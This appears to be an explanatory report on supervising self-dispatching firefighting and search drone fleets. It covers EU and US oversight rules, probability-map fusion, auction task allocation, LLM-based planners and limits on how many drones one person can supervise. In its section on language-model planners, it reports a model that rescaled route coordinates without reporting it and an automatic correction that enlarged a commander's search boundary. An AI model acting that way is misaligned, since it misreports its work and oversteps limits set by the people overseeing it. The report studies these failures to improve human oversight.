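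Manufacturers could also argue that their launch software is part of the drone and belongs under aviation law. Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts certain high-risk systems from most of the act if they are part of products that other EU laws already regulate, including unmanned aircraft under Regulation 2018/1139. The Commission must instead take the act's requirements for AI into account when it writes aviation rules.

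However, the carve-out is for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers regulated products and their safety components. Emergency dispatch is high-risk under Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The more natural reading is that collision-avoidance software can fall under the carve-out while software that chooses between alarms remains under the AI Act, even if the manufacturer sells them together.

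The exclusion of firefighting from EU aviation law supports this reading. If dispatch software were exempt from the AI Act because aviation law covered it, and the flight were exempt from EU aviation law because it was firefighting, neither set of rules would govern how the software sends help. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this for a use they specifically listed as high-risk.

The act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk systems, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. An example about emergency drones would help manufacturers and fire services, although only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the act.

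Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 also delayed the act's high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a brigade could use a self-dispatching fleet without having to meet those duties, even if point 5(d) covers the fleet.

### What Article 14 requires

If the software is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting. In a drone fleet, the person overseeing the system would need to be able to:

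- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally, for example by raising no alarms on a day of thick smoke;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly, including the smoke scores;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

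Article 26 also requires the deployer, in this case the fire service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to a call-taker who can see the fleet on a screen but has no authority to recall it would not meet this requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each launch. The act does require at least two people to separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, so its drafters could have required approval in other cases too. For emergency dispatch, a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough.

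The power to override or reverse an output lets an officer recall a drone after launch, with some loss of battery charge and time, but nobody can reverse a water drop once it has begun. An override of a drop therefore has to come before the release, through either approval or a pause long enough for someone to cancel. Article 14 doesn't state this for drones, but it follows fairly directly from the requirement that oversight be effective.

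Stopping a machine is also more complicated in the air, because a command that simply cut the motors could drop a heavy drone on a fire crew. The safe state might be hovering, landing or flying to a holding point, depending on where the drone is, and the provider would have to work out which applies where before selling the system. Experiments would be needed to show whether one person could oversee a whole fleet in practice.

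### EASA's levels of human and machine authority

EASA has proposed a more detailed scale than the AI Act's single standard of oversight. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides AI into three levels, each with two parts. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to a fire fleet.

| Level | What the software does | In a fire fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Marks possible smoke on a camera image |
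| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Recommends a drone, and an officer decides whether to send it |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a person's direction | Flies to a target that an officer has chosen |
| 2B | Shares the work and decisions with a person who supervises and can take over | Launches and assigns sectors while a pilot follows each step |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, but a person can override it | Runs the mission and alerts a pilot when it needs attention |
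| 3B | Decides and acts without the possibility of override | Completes a drop after losing contact with everyone |

The difference between levels 2B and 3A is useful for self-dispatch. A human is on the loop at both levels, but the pilot follows the mission at 2B and may be doing something else at 3A until an alert arrives. A veto is much less useful to a pilot who first has to work out what is happening. One fleet could also use different levels for different decisions, such as 3A for launching a camera and 1B for a drop.

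EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves the more advanced automation of Level 3 for later. Manufacturers therefore have more guidance for software that works with an attentive pilot than for a fleet that alerts a pilot only when needed. Even final standards might not bind a national fire service whose flights fall outside EU aviation law, though the service could require them in its contracts.

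### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no direct equivalent of Annex III for fire services, but the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

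The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, which include emergency services and fire safety systems. It presumes the same of AI that controls the physical movement of vehicles, including aircraft, where this could seriously injure people. A Forest Service fleet that launched itself and dropped water would easily fit both descriptions. The agency could argue that neither presumption should apply to a small camera drone in an empty valley, but it would need to document its reasons.

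Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. These practices became mandatory in April 2026. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An early trial might be exempt from the full requirements if it is a limited pilot programme.

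Like Article 14, the memorandum doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't specify how many seconds an operator must have to intervene. One agency could decide that a recall button is suitable for a camera flight but that a person must approve a drop, while another agency could decide differently about the same fleet.

M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not cities or states, so a city fire department could run the same software on its own fires without following it. If the department helped fight a federal fire, the federal agency would have to decide whether it was only receiving the city's pictures or using the city's AI to make its own decisions.

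## How drones share sensor data and divide the work

The EU's AI Act and the American memorandum both call for someone to oversee a fleet like this, and that person needs to understand what its software is doing. Once the drones are in the air, the software keeps a shared map of where the fire or missing person might be and assigns each drone its next destination. A mistake in the map quickly leads to a poor division of work, because the software won't send a drone to a place the map shows as nearly empty.

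### The probability map

The software divides the search area into cells and gives each one a probability of containing the target. The starting probabilities come from what people already know, such as where a missing walker parked. The simulated searches in *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) start with a bell-shaped spread of probability around the target's last known position.

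After each look, the software updates the map with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that a drone searches a cell and finds nobody. If it never reports a person who isn't there, the new probability is:

(p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the old probability and m is the chance of overlooking a person who is in the cell. Take a cell at 20%, searched by a drone that finds a person 70% of the time, so that m is 0.3. With "miss" meaning a look that finds nobody, the results are:

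- after one miss, (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%
- after two independent misses, (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

If only one person is missing, the probability that this cell loses goes to the other cells. The first miss divides every other cell's probability by 0.86, so a cell at 10% rises to about 11.6%. On a fire map, several cells can burn at once, so finding no fire in one cell doesn't make fire more likely in the others.

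If the camera software sometimes reports people who aren't there, the formula needs a term for false alarms, like the one in *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022). With a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 5%, a single sighting would raise the probability that the person is in the 20% cell to 78%. That would justify sending a drone back for a closer look, but not calling off the search elsewhere.

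The calculation also assumes that the person doesn't move, as Abdelnaby and Leahy's update does. A lost walker can wander into a cell an hour after a drone searched it. Software could give old results less weight over time, but according to the paper, this would weaken a correct peak on the map as much as a false one.

As with false alarms, the looks have to be independent. Tree cover that hid someone from one drone will probably hide them from a second at the same height, so the cell's probability should stay near 7%. A searcher who knows the wood could point this out, but no one could tell from the formula alone.

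### Counting one look twice

Independence can also fail when drones relay each other's results by radio. Suppose drone A searches the 20% cell, finds nobody, and reports this to drones B and C. B adds A's result to its own map and sends that map to C, so C receives the same result twice. If C's software treats the two reports as separate looks, it lowers the cell's probability to 2% instead of 7%.

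This can easily change where the fleet goes. If the next-best cell has a 4% chance of holding the person, searching it has about a 3% chance of finding them. Another look at the 7% cell has about a 5% chance (0.07 × 0.7), so C should go back. But if the first cell is wrongly put at 2%, another look there seems to have only a 1.5% chance of finding the person, and C flies on. The person would be in the abandoned cell in about seven of every 100 searches that reached this point.

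Funk, Dagan and colleagues call this "double counting" or "rumor propagation" in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023), and describe the case where a drone's own data circulates back to it. It can also exaggerate a sighting. With the 5% false-alarm rate above, one sighting counted twice would take the cell from 20% to 98%. If the fleet's rule allowed a water drop above 90%, a single bad image counted twice could push the cell past that threshold without anyone taking a second look.

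The simplest remedy is to label every look, for example "drone A, cell 14, 21:06", so that a drone can discard copies. Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging*, argue that sending full histories would use too much bandwidth, and prefer to exchange maps. Their argument is convincing for a camera that covers hundreds of cells in each frame, but less so for their own simulations, where a drone looks at one cell at a time. At one look a second, a 20-minute flight would produce 1,200 short entries, compared with the 10,000 cells in their example of a large map.

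Drones can also send only what is new. In *Multi-UAV Active Sensing with Information Gain-based Planning and Belief Fusion* (Habibi and Marques, 2026), each drone keeps a separate "news belief", a map of what it has observed since its last contact. This map has to start at a neutral 50% in every cell, because if it started at 20%, the receiving drone would count that starting estimate twice, and a single miss would again bring the cell down to about 2%.

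Both methods can fail when messages go missing. If A clears its news map after sending a message that never arrives, B won't learn what A saw. If A resends unlabelled news to be safe, B may count it twice. As *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) explains, a dropped message leaves two robots with different records of what they have already shared.

Cautious averaging avoids the need for such records. Its best-known form is covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of two estimates and so can't count the same evidence twice. Funk and colleagues criticise it for often being too conservative. An equal-weight version for probability maps, applied to the 20% cell, shows why:

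| What drones A and B have seen | Correct value | If the software assumes separate looks | Cautious average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss by A, which B has copied | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| One separate miss each | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| One miss by A, nothing from B | 7% | 7% | 12% |

The bottom row shows that a single weight for the whole map discounts what a drone has seen in places that only it has visited. *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) also identifies this weakness. To avoid it, Abdelnaby and Leahy set the weights cell by cell, according to how often each drone has been there. After one visit, A's map would get two-thirds of the weight in this cell, putting the cell at about 11%. They reset the visit counts after each merge so that an old visit doesn't add weight again.

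In a search for a missing person, cautious errors are usually better because they send a drone back to a cell it could have skipped, while the opposite error can leave the person behind. But going back still takes time, and someone in cold water may not have long, so a fleet with a good radio link should label each observation and keep its estimates accurate.

Abdelnaby and colleagues warn that rounding a cell's probability to zero can permanently exclude the person's true location. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, so the cell stays at zero even if a drone later flies over the person and reports a sighting. Setting a minimum value for every cell would prevent this, but a minimum of 1 in 100,000 across 10,000 cells would take up 10% of the total probability.

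Drones can also merge their maps too early. If they all adopt the same map while they still know very little, they tend to search the same places. Abdelnaby and Leahy let drones merge maps only once their combined uncertainty falls below a threshold. Across 103,680 simulated trials, their main method put an average of 58.9% more probability on the target's true cell than simple averaging did. A commander would still want to see everything the fleet has found during the early search, so the control station could combine the results for display while leaving the drones' own maps separate.

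### Dividing the work by auction

Once there is a map, a central computer can decide where each drone goes, if every drone can reach it by radio. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) instead describes underground search drones, built for a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, that each make their own plan. Each drone keeps the latest map it has received from each of the others. One drone passed its map to a second, which then launched and headed for the nearest unexplored edge.

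Auctions are a more formal way for drones to share out tasks without a central computer. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It works like this:

1. Each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, its "bundle". It keeps adding the task that would score highest given what is already on the list, and that score is its bid.
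2. The drones send their neighbours the highest bid they have heard for each task and the name of the bidder.
3. The highest bid wins. A drone that has lost a task removes it, along with everything it added afterwards, because those later bids assumed it would go there first.
4. The drones bid again for whatever they can still win, until the lists stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, no task ends up on two drones' lists. They also proved a limit on how poor the result can be. The drones only need to agree on the bids, so they can reach agreement even if they have different information about the situation. They may therefore agree on how to divide up the wrong tasks.

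In an invented example, two drones have three places to check along a straight river. Drone A is at kilometre 0, drone B is at kilometre 10, and both fly one kilometre a minute. A bid is 20 points minus the number of minutes until the drone would arrive, ignoring time spent searching at each place.

| Place | A's bid | B's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, kilometre 2 | 18 | 12 | A |
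| Weir, kilometre 6 | 14 | 16 | B |
| Boathouse, kilometre 9 | 11 | 19 | B |

Both drones begin with all three places on their lists. After the exchange, A has lost the weir to B, so it removes the weir from its list, along with the boathouse, which it had added later. It can't outbid B for either, so it keeps only the footbridge. B drops the footbridge, then flies to the boathouse and the weir. After four minutes, the drones have checked all three places and flown a total of six kilometres.

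The auction can run again when something changes. Suppose that after two minutes a caller reports shouting at kilometre 4. A has just reached the footbridge, two minutes from the caller's location. B is at kilometre 8, four minutes away, so A wins the new task.

The 20 points are a human choice. If the incident commander made the weir worth 40, a drone might go there first and leave someone waiting at the boathouse. Whoever sets these values may therefore be ranking survivors, which is a moral question as well as a technical one.

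### What happens when the radio link fails

If the link fails before A and B exchange any bids, each drone records itself as the winner of all three tasks. A flies to the footbridge, the weir and the boathouse, and B flies the same route in reverse. They make six visits instead of three and fly 17 kilometres instead of six. They also meet head-on at kilometre 5 after five minutes, so they need to be at different heights to avoid a collision.

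A failure after the auction can leave a task undone. If B crashes after checking the boathouse but before checking the weir, and the link is down, A gets no message to take over and the weir goes unchecked. With a working link, a fault message could reopen the task so that A could go instead.

A time limit would help. For example, drone A could head for the weir if it had received nothing from B after eight minutes. This risks a wasted visit if B has only flown behind a hill. That risk is usually acceptable in a search, but two drones that each carry one load of water might empty both on the same hot spot while another one burns.

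*CC-OPI* (2026) reports that auction methods get substantially worse once communication falls below the level they need. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, cite earlier tests in which lost messages left some tasks with two robots and others with none. Their benchmark compares six methods in 112,500 simulated missions, each with four robots and ten targets, under 25 communication conditions.

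In one part of the benchmark, the robots had to agree on an allocation before they moved. A version of CBBA for irregular communication became unstable or failed to produce a usable allocation as the link got worse. So did DGA, which repeatedly improves plans for the whole team. DMCHBA, in which each robot solves the same matching problem for itself, stayed stable in every condition.

But once the robots were moving, DGA had the shortest average finishing time under poor communication, at 24.49 steps, compared with 24.78 for DMCHBA. A method can therefore finish quickly without first settling on a plan. If a commander has to approve the plan before launch, DMCHBA looks like the better choice, because it is nearly as fast and its plan stays the same long enough for the commander to read it.

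The benchmark probably understates the danger of a lost link. Its simulated robots announced each move to avoid collisions, and the simulation never dropped those announcements. A real radio failure could easily block them along with all other messages.

### Planners built on language models

Someone has to list the tasks before drones can divide them by auction. Several research teams now use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to turn a spoken or written instruction into tasks and routes. The resulting plan can read well and still be wrong, so it matters who checks it before the drones fly.

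*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which drones fly only after an operator approves the plan. The operator speaks or draws on a map, and the planner returns a short summary, its reasoning and the code that would fly the drones. If the operator rejects the plan, the planner treats the correction as a constraint and tries again. This puts the operator in the loop, because the drones can't fly without confirmation, although the paper calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop".

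Ten operators tried four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, so each method had 100 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched with an infrared camera, and the third relayed radio signals:

| Method | Successful missions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Basic language model, without rescue knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds |
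| Full planner, no human review | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full planner with human review | 94% | 463 seconds |

Review added 76 seconds and prevented most of the failures, which strongly supports asking a person first. But some of the benefit may have come later in the mission. Half of the failures without review were collisions with wind zones, which appeared at random places more than a minute into a scene, so an operator looking at the plan before take-off may not have been able to foresee them.

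The comparison with hand-written code is less useful. With 100 trials each, the difference between 94% and 87% could be due to chance, and rescue pilots don't normally write Python during an emergency. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary map on which the operator draws search areas.

In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the operator does even less, starting the mission with one sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A model that handles both text and images marks up to 15 points on an older aerial map, and a fixed program divides them among the drones. A smaller model then checks the drones' images for the incident.

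The simulated drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions, or 95.7%. Average flight time for building fires fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five. The benefit of adding drones was limited because each one still had to fly to the area and back. The second drone provided half of the saving the team estimates is possible.

UAV-SwarmAgent shows the operator the planned points on a map before dispatch. The paper doesn't describe the drones waiting for approval, so it is unclear whether the operator could stop a bad plan in time. The map would also reveal only some mistakes. In five of the 11 failed missions, the model had put no point near the incident, and someone who knew the area might have noticed the gap. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image checker missed it, an error nobody could have seen on the map beforehand.

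The software does some of the checking. In an early prototype, a language model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it and shifted every route, so the team moved the geometry into fixed code. For the same reason, forbidden areas are safer in code that the language model can't rewrite.

The operator also has a lot of work that the 95.7% success rate doesn't measure. A mission counted as a success if at least one reported image showed the incident, but a typical mission produced 37 reported images. In the typical wildfire mission, only 57% of the reported images showed the fire. At that rate, 16 of the 37 would be false alarms.

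*UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system with no human approval step before flight. A person gives an instruction, a language model turns it into positions for the drones, and a separate controller flies them there. At regular intervals, the language model compares what the drones are doing with the instruction and corrects the drones if the two differ. The paper includes a proof that the drones will stay close to the positions they receive, under certain assumptions about wind and movement. The proof doesn't cover whether those positions are the right places to search.

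In three simulated forest searches, UAVGENT sent drones to scattered points. If a drone found nobody, it reported "clear" and received another point. This discards information that a probability map would keep. With the 70% detection rate used earlier, a cell that started with a 20% chance of containing the person would still have a 7% chance after a "clear" report. When a drone found someone, all the others gathered around that person, which would be a poor choice if two people were missing.

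In one of the searches, the language model's automatic correction also enlarged the search region. That might well save a life if the first boundary was a guess, but if the commander had drawn it to keep drones away from a helicopter, enlarging the region could cause a collision. The software would need a record of which boundaries it may move.

All three planners have been tested only in simulation. UAV-SwarmAgent's tests did not model wind, batteries or obstacles, and the researchers chose its detection thresholds using the same maps on which they reported results. Ji and colleagues simulated obstacles and wind, but they acknowledge that their planner depends on good sensor data. Smoke, a dirty lens or a failing radio could lower any of these success rates, and measuring the effect would require outdoor flights.

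### The 2024 trial in Cornwall

An early outdoor test of a firefighting swarm took place at Predannack airfield in Cornwall. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service worked on it with Windracers, a British maker of self-flying cargo aircraft, and the universities of Bristol and Sheffield. The service had spent 41 days fighting a moorland fire near Bolton in 2018 and wanted a cheaper way to catch such fires early.

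The week-long trial used one Windracers ULTRA, which can carry 100 kilograms of retardant, and three smaller drones. Bristol supplied the software that coordinates the swarm, and Sheffield supplied the fire detection, which combines thermal and ordinary cameras. The aircraft "identified and approached" several small, controlled fires while fire and rescue services monitored them closely.

University of Bristol's *University researchers help develop AI-powered drones to prevent wildfires* (2024) describes a system that would also drop retardant, watch the result and fly home, with fire crews supervising. None of the partners reports a drop during the trial, or says how many fires the aircraft missed, how they divided the work, or how often a person had to step in. The trial is therefore evidence that four aircraft could find and approach small fires outdoors, with people nearby who knew where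 the fires were.

The partners say a swarm could cover an area the size of Greece, but they are projecting from a week at one airfield. The University of Sheffield quotes Lyudmila Mihaylova, who works on the detection software, as saying that autonomous detection across large, remote areas "has not been fully achieved yet". Firefighters' use of the system also still needed regulatory approval.

### Where a person can step in

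Even without approving every change of task, people can direct the search at a few points, if the screen gives them what they need:

| What a person can do | What the screen has to show |
|---|---|
| Set goals and forbidden areas | The boundaries on a map, the value of each task, and which limits the software may change |
| Approve a plan | Each drone's route and arrival times, the places no drone will search, and any changes since the last approval |
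| Correct the map | Each cell's probability, how many separate looks it rests on, and when and how the drones made them |
| Reassign a drone | Its current task, battery and radio link, and what will go undone if it leaves |

Before approving a search plan, a commander needs to see which areas it leaves out. Someone looking only at the planned routes can miss that no drone will search the area where the caller's phone last connected. Ji and colleagues give the operator the full code, which is useful to an engineer investigating an accident, but a map of the areas left out would be more useful to a fire officer with a minute to decide.

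To correct the map, a person needs to see both the probabilities and the searches behind them. A cell at 2% looks the same whether two drones searched it or the software counted one drone's search twice. If the screen also shows "one search, from 100 metres, 40 minutes ago", a search leader can see that something is wrong and send a drone back.

People can also cause double counting. Suppose a witness phones the emergency line and then tells a firefighter the same story. If the call-taker and the firefighter both enter it, the map may count it as two independent sightings. Reports from people therefore need labels, as the drones' observations do, naming both the witness and the person who entered the report.

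When a commander reassigns a drone, the auction may undo the change. Suppose the commander in the river example wants A at the weir because it has the better camera. B's bid of 16 is still higher than A's 14, so the next round of bidding would give the weir back to B. The commander's order therefore has to lock the task to A, and the other drones then need to bid again for any tasks A has given up.

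Every correction also has to reach the drones. A drone that has lost contact behind a ridge will continue with its old task and map, even though the commander's screen shows the new ones, and the commander can't monitor or redirect it until contact returns. The screen should therefore show which drones have confirmed an order and how old each one's last report is. One person may be able to follow fewer drones at this level of detail than the auction can handle.

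## How many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of drones one person can supervise without their performance falling. It depends on how long each drone can work alone and how long it takes to help one that can't. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the standard formula, which simplifies to:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a drone before its work falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If a search drone can work unattended for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. After attending to the first drone, the supervisor has just enough time to attend to four others before the first needs attention again.

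This only works if the drones need help one at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. The supervisor also needs time to remember what the next drone was doing. If that adds five seconds to each intervention, the fan-out falls to four. A surprise, such as a helicopter appearing over the ridge, could occupy the supervisor for two minutes, which is too long to leave the other drones unattended.

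Fan-out also varies with the task and the software. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an early study of simulated search robots found little benefit in giving one person more than about eight robots, and its researchers suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. In an urban search and rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't.

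### The approval queue

Waiting matters most when drones need a person's approval. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes on average, and the supervisor takes about 20 seconds to make one, three drones create 60 seconds of work every two minutes. The supervisor is then busy half the time. With five drones, the supervisor is busy 83% of the time.

If requests arrive at random, the length of each decision also varies randomly, and one person answers them in order, queueing theory gives a simple result:

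Mean time to an answer = decision time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

| Drones | Supervisor's time taken up | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 40 seconds | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 5 | 83% | 2 minutes | 61% |
| 6 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Increasing a fleet from three drones to five triples the time it takes to get an answer from the supervisor. For the same figures, the fan-out formula gives six drones, because each drone works alone for 100 seconds between 20-second decisions. With six drones, the supervisor would have no spare time, so a sensible working limit is well below that number.

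The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. This fits drones that keep searching while they wait. A drone that hovers until it gets an answer sends no other requests in the meantime, so the queue stays shorter. With five such drones, the mean time to an answer is only about 40 seconds, but each drone spends more than a quarter of its flight waiting, or over five minutes on a 20-minute battery.

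Averages can make a fleet look much easier to supervise than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the robots' task, but warns that these averages don't rule out many simultaneous alerts or long waits. The paper suggests staggering the robots' work to spread out requests. A fire service can stagger battery changes, but it can't schedule when drones find new hot spots.

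Approval becomes a bottleneck when the answer usually comes too late to be useful. A drone that has found a lost walker can hover for two minutes awaiting approval with little loss. But if a drone carrying water waits from minute nine of a steadily spreading fire to minute eleven, the fire's area grows by about 49%.

Approval becomes a formality when the supervisor keeps up by looking less carefully. To keep the average time to an answer at 40 seconds, a supervisor would have to decide in 15 seconds with five drones, about nine seconds with ten, and about five seconds with twenty. If comparing a drone's picture with the map takes 20 seconds, the supervisor of ten drones can't be doing it. The mission would run smoothly and the log would record a person's approval for every action, even though nobody had properly checked any of them.

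The number of requests therefore matters more than the number of drones. If the same five drones needed approval only for drops, and each sent one request every 20 minutes, the supervisor would be busy about 8% of the time and the mean time from request to answer would be 22 seconds.

### Experiments with several drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how pilots' awareness changes as a fleet grows. Pilots using the FleetScape system wear a mixed reality headset and see the drones inside a miniature model of the city. Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones on seven-minute building inspections. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

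| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload as rated by the pilot (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With ten drones instead of five, the pilots were much less aware of individual drones, but each drone covered almost as much. Someone judging the fleet by the area it covered would not have noticed the problem. With 15 drones, each drone covered less, perhaps partly because the fleet had covered about 480 of the site's 532 points and was running out of places to inspect.

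Before the main trial, Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out (the number of drones one pilot can supervise) of 10.6. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds. At that rate, ten drones would take 94% of the pilot's time, and 15 would take about 140%. The pilots coped with 15 by intervening less. One said that with a large fleet he concentrated on safety and had little capacity left to improve the routes. Re-routing made up about half of the estimated work, so dropping it would cut the load for 15 drones to roughly 70%.

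Sacrificing re-routing was reasonable on a routine inspection. In a search for a missing person, re-routing may be the supervisor's most useful contribution, because the supervisor may know something that isn't on the software's map. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper bound and treat five to ten as the practical range, but they didn't test an emergency. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights, and one said they would supervise the largest fleet, 15 drones, only in a simulator.

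A wildfire simulation at Oregon State University involved fewer aircraft but more distractions. Certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant while listening to an air boss and other aircraft crews on the radio. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) reports that the pilots managed all four successfully, even in complex situations. They performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft and a mistake could have caused a collision, especially when two aircraft entered the area at once from distant places. The account doesn't give the number of pilots or the size of the decline. Four is roughly the number of drones that the FAA typically allows one public-safety pilot to operate.

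Pilots have supervised many more drones in simulations of drone delivery. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. Each completed one hour-long simulation with about 27 to 31 drones in the air and another with about 76. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the two and generally stayed in the normal range. The paper concludes that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

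That conclusion is too strong to draw from six people, all of whom flew the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice. But the result is plausible for deliveries. Wing's drones handle most problems themselves, and the pilot mainly watches the weather and nearby aircraft and can pause the whole operation. Pausing 76 drones takes no longer than pausing 27. In an emergency, however, each drone may find something that needs a separate judgement, so the work grows with the fleet.

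Computer models can't yet establish how many drones one person can supervise. ASSURE (2021) modelled one pilot with several drones to inform the FAA's rules, and Adams and colleagues drew on that work for their own model. It predicted workload scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger, on a scale where 60 marks overload, but estimates from the pilots' heart rate, eye movements and other signals were generally below 60.

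The largest field tests used far more machines. According to *GURU* (2026), an American military research programme showed that one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but the person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

Fleets can also change size during a mission. In an online study, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. After a small drop in the number of drones, people still rated their workload higher than if the number had been low all along.

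Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that spotting a vanished drone is a task for software, so the study provides little evidence about harder decisions. It still suggests that a service should avoid giving a supervisor eight extra drones at once. A lightning storm could easily cause that in a self-launching fleet unless the launch software accounts for the supervisor's current load.

Products sold to police and fire pilots are more modest than any of these swarms. Skydio's *Multi-Drone Operations* says that one person shouldn't manually fly several aircraft at once, and describes three practical uses for multiple drones. A fresh drone can relieve one that is low on battery, one drone can watch a building from outside while another looks inside, or a second drone can go to a nearby call. Relieving a drone is easy to supervise because only one drone is working most of the time. Covering a second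 call is much harder because both calls may need a decision in the same minute.

### Missed problems and wrong suggestions

Besides overload, loss of vigilance and automation bias can cause a supervisor to miss something. Loss of vigilance is a decline in noticing rare events while watching a system that mostly works. A supervisor in this state may not notice a failing battery. Automation bias is too much trust in the machine's output. It may lead a supervisor who is looking at a picture of a warm rock to approve a water drop because the software has labelled the rock a fire.

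NASA researchers measured how often supervisors missed problems in a wildfire task. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, asked ten certified pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a fire and the bulldozer lines around it. In one scenario, a battery began to drain unusually fast. In another, the weather closed in on the whole fleet. Each pilot faced both problems with and without an assistant that gave warnings and recommended a response:

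| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted on the worsening weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average response time to the weather, among those who acted | 67 seconds | 34 seconds |

The pilots rated their workload as low in every condition, and they rated their own awareness almost the same with and without the assistant. Supervisors who miss a fault don't know they missed it, so asking them whether they feel in control is a poor way to set a limit on fleet size.

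Each trial lasted only about 15 minutes, so fatigue from a long shift can't explain the misses. The Wing study used longer sessions. About 52 minutes into each one, the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. They knew an update was due, but often took some time to notice it. A few still hadn't paused when the researchers questioned them minutes later.

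Neither experiment measured automation bias. All but one of the NASA pilots followed the assistant's recommendations in both scenarios, but the recommendations were sound. To measure the bias, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many the pilots accepted. Ji and colleagues' disaster simulations suggest that people can catch bad suggestions when they have about a minute to review a plan. Supervisors also caught errors in a field competition for underground robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement until its supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations.

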